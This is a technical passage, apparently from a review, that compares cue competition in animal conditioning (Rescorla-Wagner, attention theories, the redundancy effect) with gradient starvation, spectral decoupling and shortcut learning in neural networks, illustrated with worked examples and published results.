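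The rule could explain the result in one way. Early in training, before A has reached λ, X gains some strength that it later loses. If animals also learn faster on trials without sugar than on trials with it, Y grows slowly enough for X to remain stronger than Y for a while. This explanation is unlikely because the rats had received 360 rewarded trials with A by the time of the first test. Jones and Pearce nevertheless ran a second experiment to rule it out, with 48 rats in three groups, all tested on X.

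| Group | Training | Final strength of X under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Sugar after A and after A with X | 0 |
| Discrimination | Sugar after A with X, none after B with X | λ/3 |
| Partial | Sugar after half the trials with A and X, and half those with B and X | λ/3 if learning is equally fast with and without sugar |

In the partial group, the prediction for each compound settles, on average, at the level where gains on trials with sugar balance losses on trials without it. If animals learn equally fast from both kinds of trial, that level is λ/2, and X accounts for two thirds of it, or λ/3. If they learn twice as fast from trials with sugar, the level rises to 2λ/3, and X ends at 4λ/9. So the rule predicts more responding to X in the partial group than in the discrimination group only if animals learn faster from sugar than from its absence.

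The rats did respond more to X in the partial group than in the discrimination group (p = 0.007). They also responded more to X in the blocking group than in the discrimination group (p = 0.010), but the rule can explain this only with the opposite assumption about learning rates, so no single pair of rates fits both results.

Jones and Pearce considered several simpler explanations. Pearce and colleagues had found that rats still responded more to X than to Y after further training in which A no longer brought food and C did, which is evidence against the idea that X produces a response because it reminds the rat of A. Another possibility was that Y might be weak merely because food followed it only half the time. Uengoer, Lotz and Pearce tested this in people, who learned which foods gave an imaginary patient a stomach ache. One redundant food preceded the ache only half the time, always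 alongside another food that did the same. Participants rated it as likely a cause as X and more likely than Y, so intermittent pairing was not enough to make a cue weak. Y seems to be weak because it appears on both sides of a discrimination.

Jones and Pearce also tested the comparator hypothesis, which holds that cues compete when the animal responds, not when it learns. If so, retraining A and Y should have removed the rats' preference for B over X, but the preference remained (p = 0.045). They acknowledged that 56 trials without sugar might have been too few to change the rats' response to X.

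### Attention that changes with experience

Since 1975, several theories have dropped the assumption that a cue's salience stays fixed. Pearce and Hall (1980) accepted that physical intensity affects the speed of learning but argued that other factors must affect it too, and gave blocking as one example.

In Mackintosh's 1975 theory, each cue has its own prediction error, as in the older rules, and cues compete through attention. An animal pays more attention to a cue that predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and less to one that predicts it worse. When a loud tone and a dim light occur together, the animal learns faster about the tone, which soon becomes the better predictor. The animal then increasingly attends to the tone and ignores the light.

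In Pearce and Hall's theory, by contrast, the attention an animal pays to a cue depends on how surprising the outcome was when the cue last appeared. Once an outcome is well predicted, the animal stops learning about the cues that precede it. This explains blocking, because the new cue precedes an unsurprising outcome on the first compound trial and so loses attention afterwards. It does not explain overshadowing on the first trial, since attention changes only after the animal has seen an outcome.

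The second experiment by Alcalá and colleagues supports the idea that relevance attracts attention. Before the overshadowing task, which used new colours and characters, some participants learned a problem in which only colour predicted the shock, and others learned one in which only the character did. When characters had been relevant, colours no longer significantly overshadowed characters (p = 0.336), while characters strongly overshadowed colours. When colour had been relevant, colours were still overshadowed, but less than characters were.

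A rule with fixed saliences can't explain this, because the new cues had no history. The participants must have carried something over from one set of colours or characters to the next. But the evidence is weaker because Alcalá and colleagues analysed only participants who said afterwards that they had used the category they were trained to use. In the group trained on characters, 61% said so. This selection may have favoured people who found the relevant category easy to use.

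Attention may also help explain the redundancy effect. In Mackintosh's theory, X could gain strength because it has its own error and sugar always follows it. Y would end up weaker only if attention to it fell further than attention to X. Jones and Pearce cite two earlier rat studies that suggest this. In one, rats later learned more readily about a blocked cue than about the cue that had blocked it. In the other, they learned less readily about a cue common to both sides of a discrimination than about the cue that distinguished the two sides. But the first finding contradicts Mackintosh's account of blocking, in which animals come to ignore the blocked cue.

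Mackintosh's theory, which uses a separate error for each cue, also has difficulty explaining how animals learn that a cue signals the absence of an expected outcome, as C does in the redundancy experiment. A shared error explains this easily, because Y leads the animal to expect sugar and C must cancel that expectation. To solve this problem, Le Pelley later combined Mackintosh's rules for attention with a shared error, but the combined theory again predicts that Y ends up stronger than X.

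Sosa and Treviño adopt a more recent model by Esber and Haselgrove, which outperformed its predecessors in a simulation study. The model divides salience into three parts. A cue has some salience from its physical properties and gains more as it comes to predict important events. It loses salience when its appearance becomes predictable, for example because the animal has often met it in the same place. The surprising absence of food also counts as an important event, so a cue that is only sometimes followed by food can attract more attention than one that is always followed by food. This explains why animals and people sometimes look longest at signals with uncertain consequences.

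The model also changes the shape of the learning curve. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, learning only slows down as training goes on, but in Sosa and Treviño's simulations, a physically weak cue gains strength slowly at first, then faster as its salience rises, then slowly again. Researchers have reported such S-shaped curves in animals, but Sosa and Treviño say nobody has yet established whether weak cues reliably produce them.

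There is some direct evidence that cues compete for salience as well as for associative strength. Sosa and Treviño cite a study in which an overshadowed cue was later harder to learn about than a control cue. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an overshadowed cue has less associative strength than a control cue, but it should gain strength just as fast from the same error.

The redundancy effect remains a problem even for the Esber-Haselgrove model. The model retains a shared prediction error, and Jones and Pearce argue that any attentional theory that does so predicts that the blocked cue will be weaker than the cue common to both sides of a discrimination.

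## Proofs that one feature can slow the learning of another

In a single-layer network, replacing the squared error of the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the cross-entropy loss used by most classifiers changes how long overshadowing lasts, but not how the cues divide what the network learns. Several proofs show that one feature can slow the learning of another in networks with hidden layers, though most of them assume conditions that differ from those of an overshadowing experiment.

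### Cross-entropy in a single layer

Take the tone and light from the earlier worked example, with intensities of 1 and 0.5 and a step size of 0.4, and let the outcome follow every trial. The sum of the two cues' contributions, ΣV, is now a logit. The S-shaped function turns it into P, the probability that the network gives to the outcome. Gradient descent on cross-entropy loss changes each cue's contribution by

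ΔVᵢ = ηxᵢ²(1 − P).

This formula differs from the earlier one only in the error, which is now 1 − P instead of λ − ΣV. The tone still gains four times as much as the light on every step, so the ratio of their strengths stays four to one. But P never quite reaches 1, so neither cue's strength levels off.

If we treat the steps as a continuous flow, the total logit S after t steps satisfies

S + exp(S) = 1 + kt,

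where k is the sum of ηxᵢ² over the cues present. It is 0.5 for the compound and 0.1 for the light alone. After 1,000 steps of compound training, S is about 6.2. The light contributes a fifth of this, or 1.24, which by itself gives a probability of 0.78. A light trained alone for 1,000 steps has a logit of 4.57 and gives a probability of 0.99.

| Steps | Probability from the light, trained alone | Probability from the light, trained with the tone |
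|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.85 |

When the light is trained with the tone, the prediction from the light keeps improving, but extremely slowly. The predicted odds of the outcome grow as the fifth root of the number of steps, whereas they grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps when the light is trained alone. Reaching a probability of 0.99 from the light takes about 19 billion steps with the tone and about 1,000 without it.

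Whether this overshadowing is permanent depends on the measure. Both probabilities eventually approach 1, so the difference in the network's confidence disappears. In logits, the overshadowed light's strength relative to the control's falls towards one fifth, the same 80% loss that the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also studied the hinge loss, under which the error stays at full size until the output reaches 1 and then drops to zero. In the example, the tone would gain 0.4 and the light 0.1 on each of the first two steps, as they would if trained alone. Training would then stop with the light at 0.2, whereas a light trained alone would reach 1. The final proportions are the same as under the other two losses, although training reaches them differently.

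### A common feature and a rare one

The proof by Tachet des Combes and colleagues concerns features that differ in frequency. Every example of one class contains feature A, and a fraction p of them also contain feature B. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so any example containing B belongs to the first class. The network has one hidden layer, and both features have the same intensity.

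Let a and b be the weights that connect the two features to a hidden unit, and z the weight from that unit to the output. The probabilities P(A) and P(AB) are those the network gives to the correct class for an example with A alone and for one with both. During training, the weights grow at the rates

a′ = (1 − p)z(1 − P(A)) + pz(1 − P(AB))

b′ = pz(1 − P(AB)).

B's weight, b, grows only on the fraction p of examples that contain B, and A has already reduced the error on all of them. A's weight, a, also grows on the remaining examples, where the error is at least as large because B is not there to reduce it. So a grows at least 1/p times as fast as b. If a also starts at least 1/p times as large as b, then b can never exceed p times a.

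Suppose training stops when the network gives examples with only A a probability of 99.99% (a logit of 9.2). If one in ten examples contains B (p = 0.1), B's logit is then at most 0.92, so the network gives an example with only B a probability of at most 72%. That limit is 99% if half the examples contain B, and 52% if one in a hundred does.

At least in a single-layer network, B's rarity accounts for very little of its weakness. By the time the network gives 99.99% to A, it gives about 66% to B. In a calculated single-cue control, where the same number of examples with B come without A, it gives B about 99.9%.

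The proof for the hidden layer makes the strong assumptions that each hidden unit responds to only one class from the start and that its output weight already has the right sign. It also requires A to start ahead, which favours the conclusion, though Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a second version without this requirement, with a slightly looser limit on B.

In conditioning terms, this is the mixture of trials that Jones and Pearce used for cues A and X, not the overshadowing procedure. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, B would end with no strength, because a negative error would remove whatever it had gained early on. A cross-entropy network can't make this correction because its error on these trials, 1 − P, is always positive, so B's weight never falls.

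Jones and Pearce's rats also kept responding to X. A one-layer classifier trained on all the trials in that experiment would even rank X above Y, the order that the rule gets wrong. X would slowly gain strength, while Y, the cue common to the trials with B and C, would stay at zero because the trials with and without sugar would push it equally in opposite directions. The agreement may be a coincidence, because it depends on the classifier initially giving sugar a 50% chance, whereas a rat presumably starts out expecting no sugar.

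Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested their idea on photographs of cats and dogs, 12,500 of each. They made every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker, so that the pixel values of each class fell in its own half of the range. A standard deep network trained on these pictures classified new pictures altered in the same way perfectly. On unaltered pictures, its accuracy was 43.2%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that brightness, the most frequent feature, had starved all the others.

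The result shows that the network relied on brightness, but it is weak evidence for starvation. Tachet des Combes and colleagues didn't report a control network trained on the untouched pictures. Even with one, the test couldn't show whether brightness had kept the network from learning about ears and whiskers or had only outweighed them in its decisions, because untouched pictures also differ in brightness. Pictures adjusted to the same average brightness would have made a better test.

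The experiment also doesn't isolate frequency, the subject of the proof. Brightness was present in every picture and changed nearly every pixel, so it was an intense feature as well as a common one.

### Features as directions

*Gradient Starvation* proves a result about features that differ in strength. The proof assumes the kernel regime, the limit of very wide networks in which training changes how the network weights its features but barely changes the features themselves. The network's output is then a weighted sum, as in a single layer, but with many more inputs. Each training example becomes a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving how much the output would rise if that weight rose slightly.

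Many of these numbers vary together from example to example. Singular value decomposition separates them into independent patterns, and the paper calls each pattern a feature. A feature is therefore a direction in the space of weights, and needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise in a picture.

Each feature has a strength, s, which measures how large the pattern is across the training examples. This corresponds to a cue's intensity, not its associative strength. The network's response to the feature, z, measures how much the trained network uses it. The paper defines feature i as starving feature j if increasing sᵢ² lowers the network's final response to j.

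With cross-entropy loss, the weights could grow forever. The proof therefore adds weight decay, a commonly used penalty on large weights, so that training converges and the response has a final value.

Theorem 2 of the paper covers the simplest case in which two features can interfere. One example consists almost entirely of feature 1 and another almost entirely of feature 2, with a small overlap between them. If feature 1 is stronger, strengthening it further lowers the final response to feature 2. The proof uses approximations that are accurate only for a small overlap and light weight decay. In a numerical demonstration with a much larger overlap, the response to feature 2 kept falling as the strength of feature 1 rose from 2 to 6, while the strength of feature 2 stayed at 2.

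The features affect each other because they overlap. A little of feature 1 is present in the second example and helps to classify it, so as feature 1 grows stronger, less error remains on that example and the network learns less of feature 2 from it. But feature 2 also points slightly the wrong way in the first example, which holds back its learning. As feature 1 comes to classify the first example, this opposing pressure weakens, which helps feature 2. Strengthening feature 1 slows the learning of feature 2 overall only if feature 1 is the stronger of the two, and the formula in the proof changes sign if it is weaker.

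This limits what the theorem can establish about overshadowing. It compares a strong rival with a slightly stronger one, whereas a single-cue control removes the rival completely. Weakening a strong rival until it is gone means passing through the range in which the inequality reverses.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule satisfies a similar inequality without that restriction. When two cues always occur together, raising the salience of one lowers the final strength of the other, regardless of which is more salient. In the worked example, doubling the tone's intensity from 1 to 2 would reduce the light's share of λ from 20% to about 6%.

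However, the rule's inequality compares cues and the theorem's compares directions in the data, and cues that always occur together may not have separate directions. Every compound trial in the worked example has the same inputs, 1 for the tone and 0.5 for the light, so a singular value decomposition finds only one direction, in which the tone and light rise together in a ratio of two to one. There is no second feature to starve, so the theorem does not cover pure overshadowing.

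The same difficulty arises whenever two cues point to the right answer on the same examples. Features found by singular value decomposition must be orthogonal, meaning that the products of their values sum to zero over all the examples. Two cues that always favour the correct label have only positive products, so the decomposition can't treat them as separate features.

The two meanings of "feature" also explain a conjecture in the paper's appendix. Other researchers had found that classifiers trained on squared error are more robust than those trained on cross-entropy, and the appendix suggests this could be because squared error causes no gradient starvation. The conjecture is puzzling because the Rescorla-Wagner rule uses squared error and still produces cue competition.

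A linear model trained on squared error learns each direction in the data independently, so strengthening one doesn't affect the response to another. But cues that occur together share a direction, and the more intense cue gains more of the weight along it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows that such a model can rely on a spurious feature, to an extent that depends on how the features vary together and on the penalty on the model's weights. Changing the loss therefore doesn't always prevent shortcuts.

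### A proof with a control

A more recent proof, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), comes closer to an overshadowing experiment. It covers a network with one hidden layer, trained by ordinary gradient descent on small batches of new examples. Unlike the analysis in *Gradient Starvation*, it lets training change the features themselves. The core feature is an XOR rule, in which the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input alone predicts the label. The shortcut is a simple additional input.

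Earlier work had established roughly how many examples such a network needs to learn the XOR rule without a shortcut. The new proof shows that when the shortcut is correlated with the label as strongly as possible, that many examples are no longer enough, and the network relies on the shortcut instead. Learning the rule without the shortcut serves as a single-cue control.

The paper's preliminary evidence suggests that when the shortcut has a weaker correlation, the network eventually learns the XOR rule but does not forget the shortcut, and that separate groups of hidden units come to handle each. In the earlier simulation with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the more reliable cue also dominated in the end, but the less reliable one lost all its strength.

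*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) takes as established that simple shortcuts compete with harder rules, and investigates how this competition depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. This is reasonable to check because the proofs described here mostly concern plain gradient descent.

Some recent work uses the term "gradient starvation" more loosely. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies it to transformers, the networks behind most language models, to explain why they learn grammatical structure before meaning. Its proof assumes that the loss has much higher curvature in the directions that matter for syntax, and concludes that the gradient is larger there. But in the approximation the proof uses, progress in each direction depends only on the remaining error in that direction, so the network would learn meaning just as slowly if it had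 no syntax to learn.

### Penalising confidence

If gradient starvation happens because a network becomes confident too early, then limiting its confidence should leave more error for the other features. *Gradient Starvation* tests this with spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits:

loss = cross-entropy + (c/2) × the sum of the squared logits.

The constant c sets the size of the penalty. A network can reduce its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses, or by learning a new one. The penalty discourages the first option. In the kernel regime, the paper proves that the final error on each training example no longer depends on the other examples, so strengthening one feature doesn't reduce the response to another.

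As with the theorem, this result is about directions. For the tone and light of the worked example, the penalty changes the learning rule to

ΔVᵢ = ηxᵢ²(1 − P − cΣV).

The error now reaches zero at a finite logit, much as it does in the Rescorla-Wagner rule once the prediction reaches λ. The tone and light still divide that logit four to one. If c is set so that the logit settles at 3, a light trained alone gives a probability of 95%, while a light trained with the tone and then tested alone gives 65%, however long the training lasts. Spectral decoupling therefore cannot prevent overshadowing between two cues that always occur together in the same proportions.

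Spectral decoupling can help when the strong feature separates some examples better than others. In the demonstration with two classes of points on a plane, the horizontal coordinate separated some points by a wide margin and others only barely. The penalty discourages very large logits on the easy points, so the network gets a lower loss by giving all the points logits of similar size, which requires the vertical coordinate too. With spectral decoupling, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates.

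*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) connects spectral decoupling to whitening, an older technique that rotates and rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. For a linear model, spectral decoupling is equivalent to whitening the data and then applying ordinary weight decay. Both methods remove the advantage a feature gets from varying over a wider range.

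In one of their simulations, a shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and was five times the scale of a more reliable core feature. There were also about 2,000 inputs of pure noise. A model trained in the ordinary way relied heavily on the shortcut and used the noise to memorise the exceptions, so the shortcut survived. In the Rescorla-Wagner examples, the learner had no noise to memorise the exceptions with, so they eventually shifted strength to the more reliable cue.

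After whitening, the classifier relied mainly on the core feature. For these settings, the limit that Holstege and colleagues derive gives weights of about 0.97 to the core feature and 0.02 to the shortcut.

Holstege and colleagues also applied whitening to the features of already trained networks. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the shortcut is a negation word. They suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in their sense, and may sometimes be needed for the right answer.

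### Tests of spectral decoupling

The best-known test in *Gradient Starvation* uses Colored MNIST, in which a network must classify handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. Each digit is red or green. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, and the experimenters combined the two sets. In the test set, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that used shape perfectly would score 75%.

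| Training method | Accuracy on the training set | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Cross-entropy with spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Cross-entropy on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network trained on grey digits is a single-cue control for shape. Spectral decoupling scored within five points of that network. It also roughly matched two other methods, though they need to know which training set each picture came from and it does not.

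Both the ordinary network and the one trained with spectral decoupling learned to use colour, since both scored 9.4% when the experimenters removed the digits and left only the reversed colours. The ordinary network's confidence in its answers was nearly total, while the other's was much lower. With the digits restored, accuracy rose to 23.9% for the ordinary network and 67.2% for the one trained with spectral decoupling.

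This fits the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better learning about shape. A penalty on logits also shrinks the contribution of colour, so shape could determine the answer more often even if the network had learned no more about shape. The ordinary network must have learned something about shape too, because the digits more than doubled its accuracy.

Colour was also the better predictor in training: it agreed with the label about 85% of the time, compared with 75% for shape. A Rescorla-Wagner learner would favour colour for that reason alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate competition between equally predictive features.

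In CelebA, the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Most of the blond people in the training pictures were women, and blond men appeared in only 0.85% of the pictures. An ordinary network classified 94.6% of test pictures correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, the worst group. With spectral decoupling, worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell to 91.6%. A method that used gender labels during training reached 87.8% in the worst group.

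For this task, the experimenters changed the penalty to pull the logits towards a separate target for each hair colour instead of towards zero, and they gave each colour its own penalty size. They chose all four numbers to maximise accuracy in the worst group. Blond was much rarer than dark, and different targets can shift the boundary between the two classes by themselves, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to starvation.

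The Colored MNIST result also depended on settings that the experimenters chose by test-set performance, as they did for the competing methods. The best settings turned on the penalty only after 450 training steps. The web page that accompanies *Gradient Starvation* calls this tuning "indeed cheating" and presents the result as a probe of what the network relies on, not as a fair estimate of performance.

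Another experiment used pictures of everyday objects and animals, with small changes calculated to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the altered pictures from 30.1% to 67.7% and left accuracy on ordinary pictures almost unchanged. A network that draws on more features should be harder to fool this way, but the experiment didn't measure which features the networks had learned.

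*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it measured gradients during training. In a network that combined images with other product data, the gradient for the images, the weaker source, soon shrank when all the inputs shared one loss. It stayed substantial when the researchers added auxiliary losses. In conditioning terms, the added losses move the network from a shared error back towards the separate errors of Hull's and Bush and Mosteller's rules, under which cues don't compete.

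Gains on benchmarks such as CelebA are harder to interpret. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that results differ substantially between benchmarks, and that the best methods on one can do poorly on another. A large gain on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method corrects a general fault in how networks learn.

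*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) reports an independent test that planted a dominant feature in medical images and compared five networks trained with spectral decoupling to five trained with weight decay. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, nearly to the level of a network trained on a control set. But the simple penalty on squared logits brought no improvement. The gain came from the version with adjustable targets, after extensive tuning on the test set.

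## How hidden layers change the division between features

A network with a hidden layer can give the stronger of two features far more than its Rescorla-Wagner share. In the one-layer example, the tone ended with 80% of the associative strength and the light with 20%. If each cue reaches the output through its own hidden unit and the weights start small, the tone ends with about 98%. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes in a review of such networks that a hidden layer of linear units adds nothing to what a network can compute but dramatically changes how it learns.

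### One path per cue

In this network, the tone feeds one hidden unit and the light feeds another. The network multiplies cue i's intensity, xᵢ, by a weight aᵢ on the way into its hidden unit and by a weight bᵢ on the way out. The product uᵢ = aᵢbᵢ is the path weight, and the cue's associative strength is Vᵢ = uᵢxᵢ. The loss is still the squared error.

The effect of changing aᵢ depends on the size of bᵢ, and vice versa. If the steps are small enough to treat as a continuous flow, gradient descent gives

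aᵢ′ = ηbᵢxᵢ(λ − ΣV)

bᵢ′ = ηaᵢxᵢ(λ − ΣV).

Suppose the two weights on each path start equal, or balanced. They then stay equal, and their product grows at the rate

uᵢ′ = 2ηuᵢxᵢ(λ − ΣV).

Both cues still share one prediction error. Unlike the one-layer rule, this rule has uᵢ on the right-hand side, so each path weight grows in proportion to its current size, and an early lead compounds.

The tone is twice as intense as the light (1 against 0.5), so its percentage growth rate is always twice the light's. By the time the light's path weight has grown by a factor g, the tone's has grown by g². If both start at 0.001 and λ is 1, learning stops when

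0.001g² + 0.5 × 0.001g = 1,

which gives g ≈ 31.4. The tone's path weight has then grown about 984-fold, to 0.984, and the light's about 31-fold, to 0.031. Because the light's intensity is 0.5, its associative strength is only 0.016.

Either cue trained alone would still reach a strength of 1. The light therefore loses about 98% of its strength to overshadowing, compared with 80% with one layer. The tone loses less than 2%, compared with 20%. Overshadowing is still mutual, but an experimenter would struggle to detect the tone's loss.

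This division is hard to predict from how quickly the network learns each cue alone. In the one-layer network, the light takes four times as long as the tone to reach half of λ when each is trained alone. With the hidden layer, it takes only 2.2 times as long, yet the final split is 63 to 1. Someone who estimated saliences from the two single-cue learning curves and put them into the Rescorla-Wagner rule would badly underestimate the overshadowing.

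The overshadowing also appears late. When the tone has reached half of λ, the light trained with it has a strength of 0.011, compared with 0.016 for a light trained alone for the same time. After three and a half times as much training, the light trained alone has reached 0.99, while the light trained with the tone has reached only 0.016.

In terms of associative strength, the new rule is Vᵢ′ = 2ηxᵢVᵢ(λ − ΣV), so a cue's effective salience rises with the strength it has already gained. This resembles the Esber-Haselgrove model, but here the change in salience comes from the second layer of weights, without a separate rule for attention.

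Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equation for a single path exactly. The learning curve is S-shaped, with a long plateau followed by a rapid rise, and stronger relationships between input and output take proportionally less time to learn. In their simulations, the solution roughly matched how linear networks learned from small random weights, and how a nonlinear network learned the same task.

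These solutions describe single-cue training better than compound training. Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs and initial weights under which the patterns don't interact. Each pattern then has its own error, so none can overshadow another. The 63-to-1 split requires both the compounding growth they analysed and the shared error of cues that always occur together.

### The size of the starting weights

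Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed how the split depends on the size of the starting weights. They gave each input two paths, one adding to the output and the other subtracting from it, so that even a network with large weights starts by predicting zero. Applying their solution to the tone and the light gives these strengths:

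| Starting path weight | Tone | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

When the initial weights are large, they need to change only slightly to fit the data, so the growth rates stay nearly constant and growth does not compound. In this kernel regime, the network divides the features as a one-layer model does. Small initial weights lead to what Woodworth and colleagues call the rich regime.

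In the kernel regime, this network finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared path weights, as the one-layer network does. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute path weights. That solution puts all the weight on the tone, because the tone alone can predict the outcome with a path weight of 1, while the light alone would need 2.

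The network approaches this limit slowly as its starting values shrink. Woodworth and colleagues proved that moderately large starting values are enough to come close to the kernel solution, but that they may have to be exponentially small to come close to the solution at this limit. The slow approach matters most for cues of similar intensity. A light with nine tenths of the tone's intensity gets about 45% of the strength in a one-layer network. In the two-layer network, it still gets 32% with a starting value of 0.001 and 19% with a starting value of one millionth.

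If the cues are equally intense, their path weights keep their initial ratio throughout training. If chance makes one weight ten times larger than the other at the start, it will still be ten times larger at the end, even if both began near zero. In a one-layer network, training would make such a small initial difference negligible. Two copies of a two-layer network with different starting weights could therefore learn to rely on different cues from the same data.

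A larger starting weight can also reverse the advantage of intensity. If the tone's path weight starts at 0.001 and the light's at about 0.045, they end up equally strong.

Extra layers strengthen the effect. With three weights on each path and a starting product of 0.001, the tone ends at 0.997 and the light at 0.003. Woodworth and colleagues proved that greater depth speeds up the shift away from the kernel solution.

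In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) studied a similar competition between two pathways that receive the same input. In one simulation, the other pathway learned every feature when they froze one for the first 150 epochs (passes through the training data), but the two shared the features equally when they froze it between epochs 750 and 900. They also repeated the early freeze after permanently removing one feature from the open pathway. Once released, the frozen pathway learned only that feature, so it could still learn wherever the other had left an error. This resembles blocking, except that the competitors are two routes for the same information rather than two cues.

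With cross-entropy loss, the starting size of the weights matters less in the long run, because the weights never stop growing and eventually become much larger than they were at the start. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports that infinitely long training leads to the rich solution even from arbitrarily large starting weights. From a small start, the effect is severe much sooner. After 1,000 steps, the one-layer classifier had a total logit of 6.2 and gave a probability of 78% from the light alone. A two-layer classifier with the same total logit and a starting size of 0.001 gives 51%, barely better than guessing.

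### When the cues share hidden units

These results depend on the cues having separate paths. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every hidden unit receives both cues. Because the tone is twice as intense as the light, each compound trial changes a unit's tone weight by twice as much as its light weight. If the weights start near zero, they keep this two-to-one ratio in every unit, and the strengths again settle at 0.80 for the tone and 0.20 for the light.

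Adding a hidden layer makes overshadowing more extreme only if the cues also pass through different units. A network with separate branches for images and text meets this condition by design. Preliminary evidence from the XOR study suggests that other networks may come to meet it during training.

Nonlinear units can also favour one feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues proved this for a fully connected network in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). Their data contain one simple feature, which separates the classes with a single threshold, and may contain any number of complex ones. A complex feature might be near 1 or −1 in one class and near 0 in the other, so it predicts the label perfectly but needs two thresholds. The features vary independently within each class.

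The theorem applies to an infinitely wide network trained with cross-entropy loss in the rich regime. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the trained network uses only the simple feature, however many complex features could also classify the data. A second theorem gives a similar result in the kernel regime, but only for one artificial dataset in which the simple feature is at least seven times the size of each complex one.

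A network with a hidden layer can learn the complex features when no other features are available, so its failure to use them alongside competing features isn't due to inability. A one-layer network can't learn them even without competing features.

Morwani and colleagues checked this on photographs by training a classifier with 100 hidden units on 2,048 features from a pretrained image network. For the two-class dataset b-Imagenette, they found one direction among these features that nearly determined the classifier's answers. They then combined one picture's value along that direction with another picture's values in every other direction. The classifier's answers for these hybrids matched the first picture's label 89.9% of the time and the second's 49.5% of the time.

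A second classifier, trained without that direction, was still highly accurate, so the neglected directions held usable information. Most shortcut studies lack this single-cue control. The first classifier also made some use of the neglected directions, since swapping them changed its logits by about 29%, though the answer seldom changed.

### A preference for large margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that cross-entropy produces shortcuts even in a one-layer network. An example's margin is how far its logit lies on the correct side of zero. Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can always lower the cross-entropy loss by enlarging its weights, and the examples with the smallest margins contribute most of the remaining loss. Training therefore moves towards the max-margin solution,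 which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights.

For a tone and a light that always occur together, this gives the same split as the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The two differ when the shortcut sometimes fails to match the label. Puli and colleagues simulated a core feature that always matched the label and a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large. They added 298 noise inputs and trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples.

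The classifier got every training example right, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the shortcut was reversed to match the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut where it worked and memorised the noise in the exceptions, much as in Holstege and colleagues' simulation.

The core feature alone needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, whose square is 0.01, but it misclassifies the exceptions. Each exception has its own pattern across hundreds of noise inputs, so many tiny weights can correct it while barely affecting the other examples. When there are few enough exceptions and enough noise inputs, the squared weights for the shortcut and the memorised noise add up to less than the squared weight for the core feature. Puli and colleagues proved that the classifier then depends more on the shortcut. Their theorem leaves its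 constants unspecified, so it doesn't establish that the simulation meets the conditions.

They also proved that if every training example has the same margin and there are more examples than inputs, the classifier must rely on the core feature alone. The Rescorla-Wagner rule moves a learner towards equal margins, since its error reaches zero only when the prediction equals λ on every trial. A learner that followed the rule would therefore eventually abandon this shortcut, as it did the unreliable tone in the earlier example.

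This gives spectral decoupling a different justification, because its penalty also pushes margins towards a common value. Puli and colleagues point out that it works on their linear task even though the task violates an assumption behind the *Gradient Starvation* proof. They tested spectral decoupling and three other losses that discourage large margins. The table shows worst-group accuracy on each dataset for ordinary training and spectral decoupling, averaged over two runs. CivilComments is a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not.

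| Training method and how the researchers chose its settings | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, by worst-group accuracy | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling, by worst-group accuracy | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary, without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, without group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The gain on CelebA is much smaller than in *Gradient Starvation*, mostly because the ordinary network did far better than the 40.4% reported there. Puli and colleagues found that changing its learning rate and weight decay could shift its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, so careful tuning may produce much of the gain that seemed to come from the penalty.

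### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

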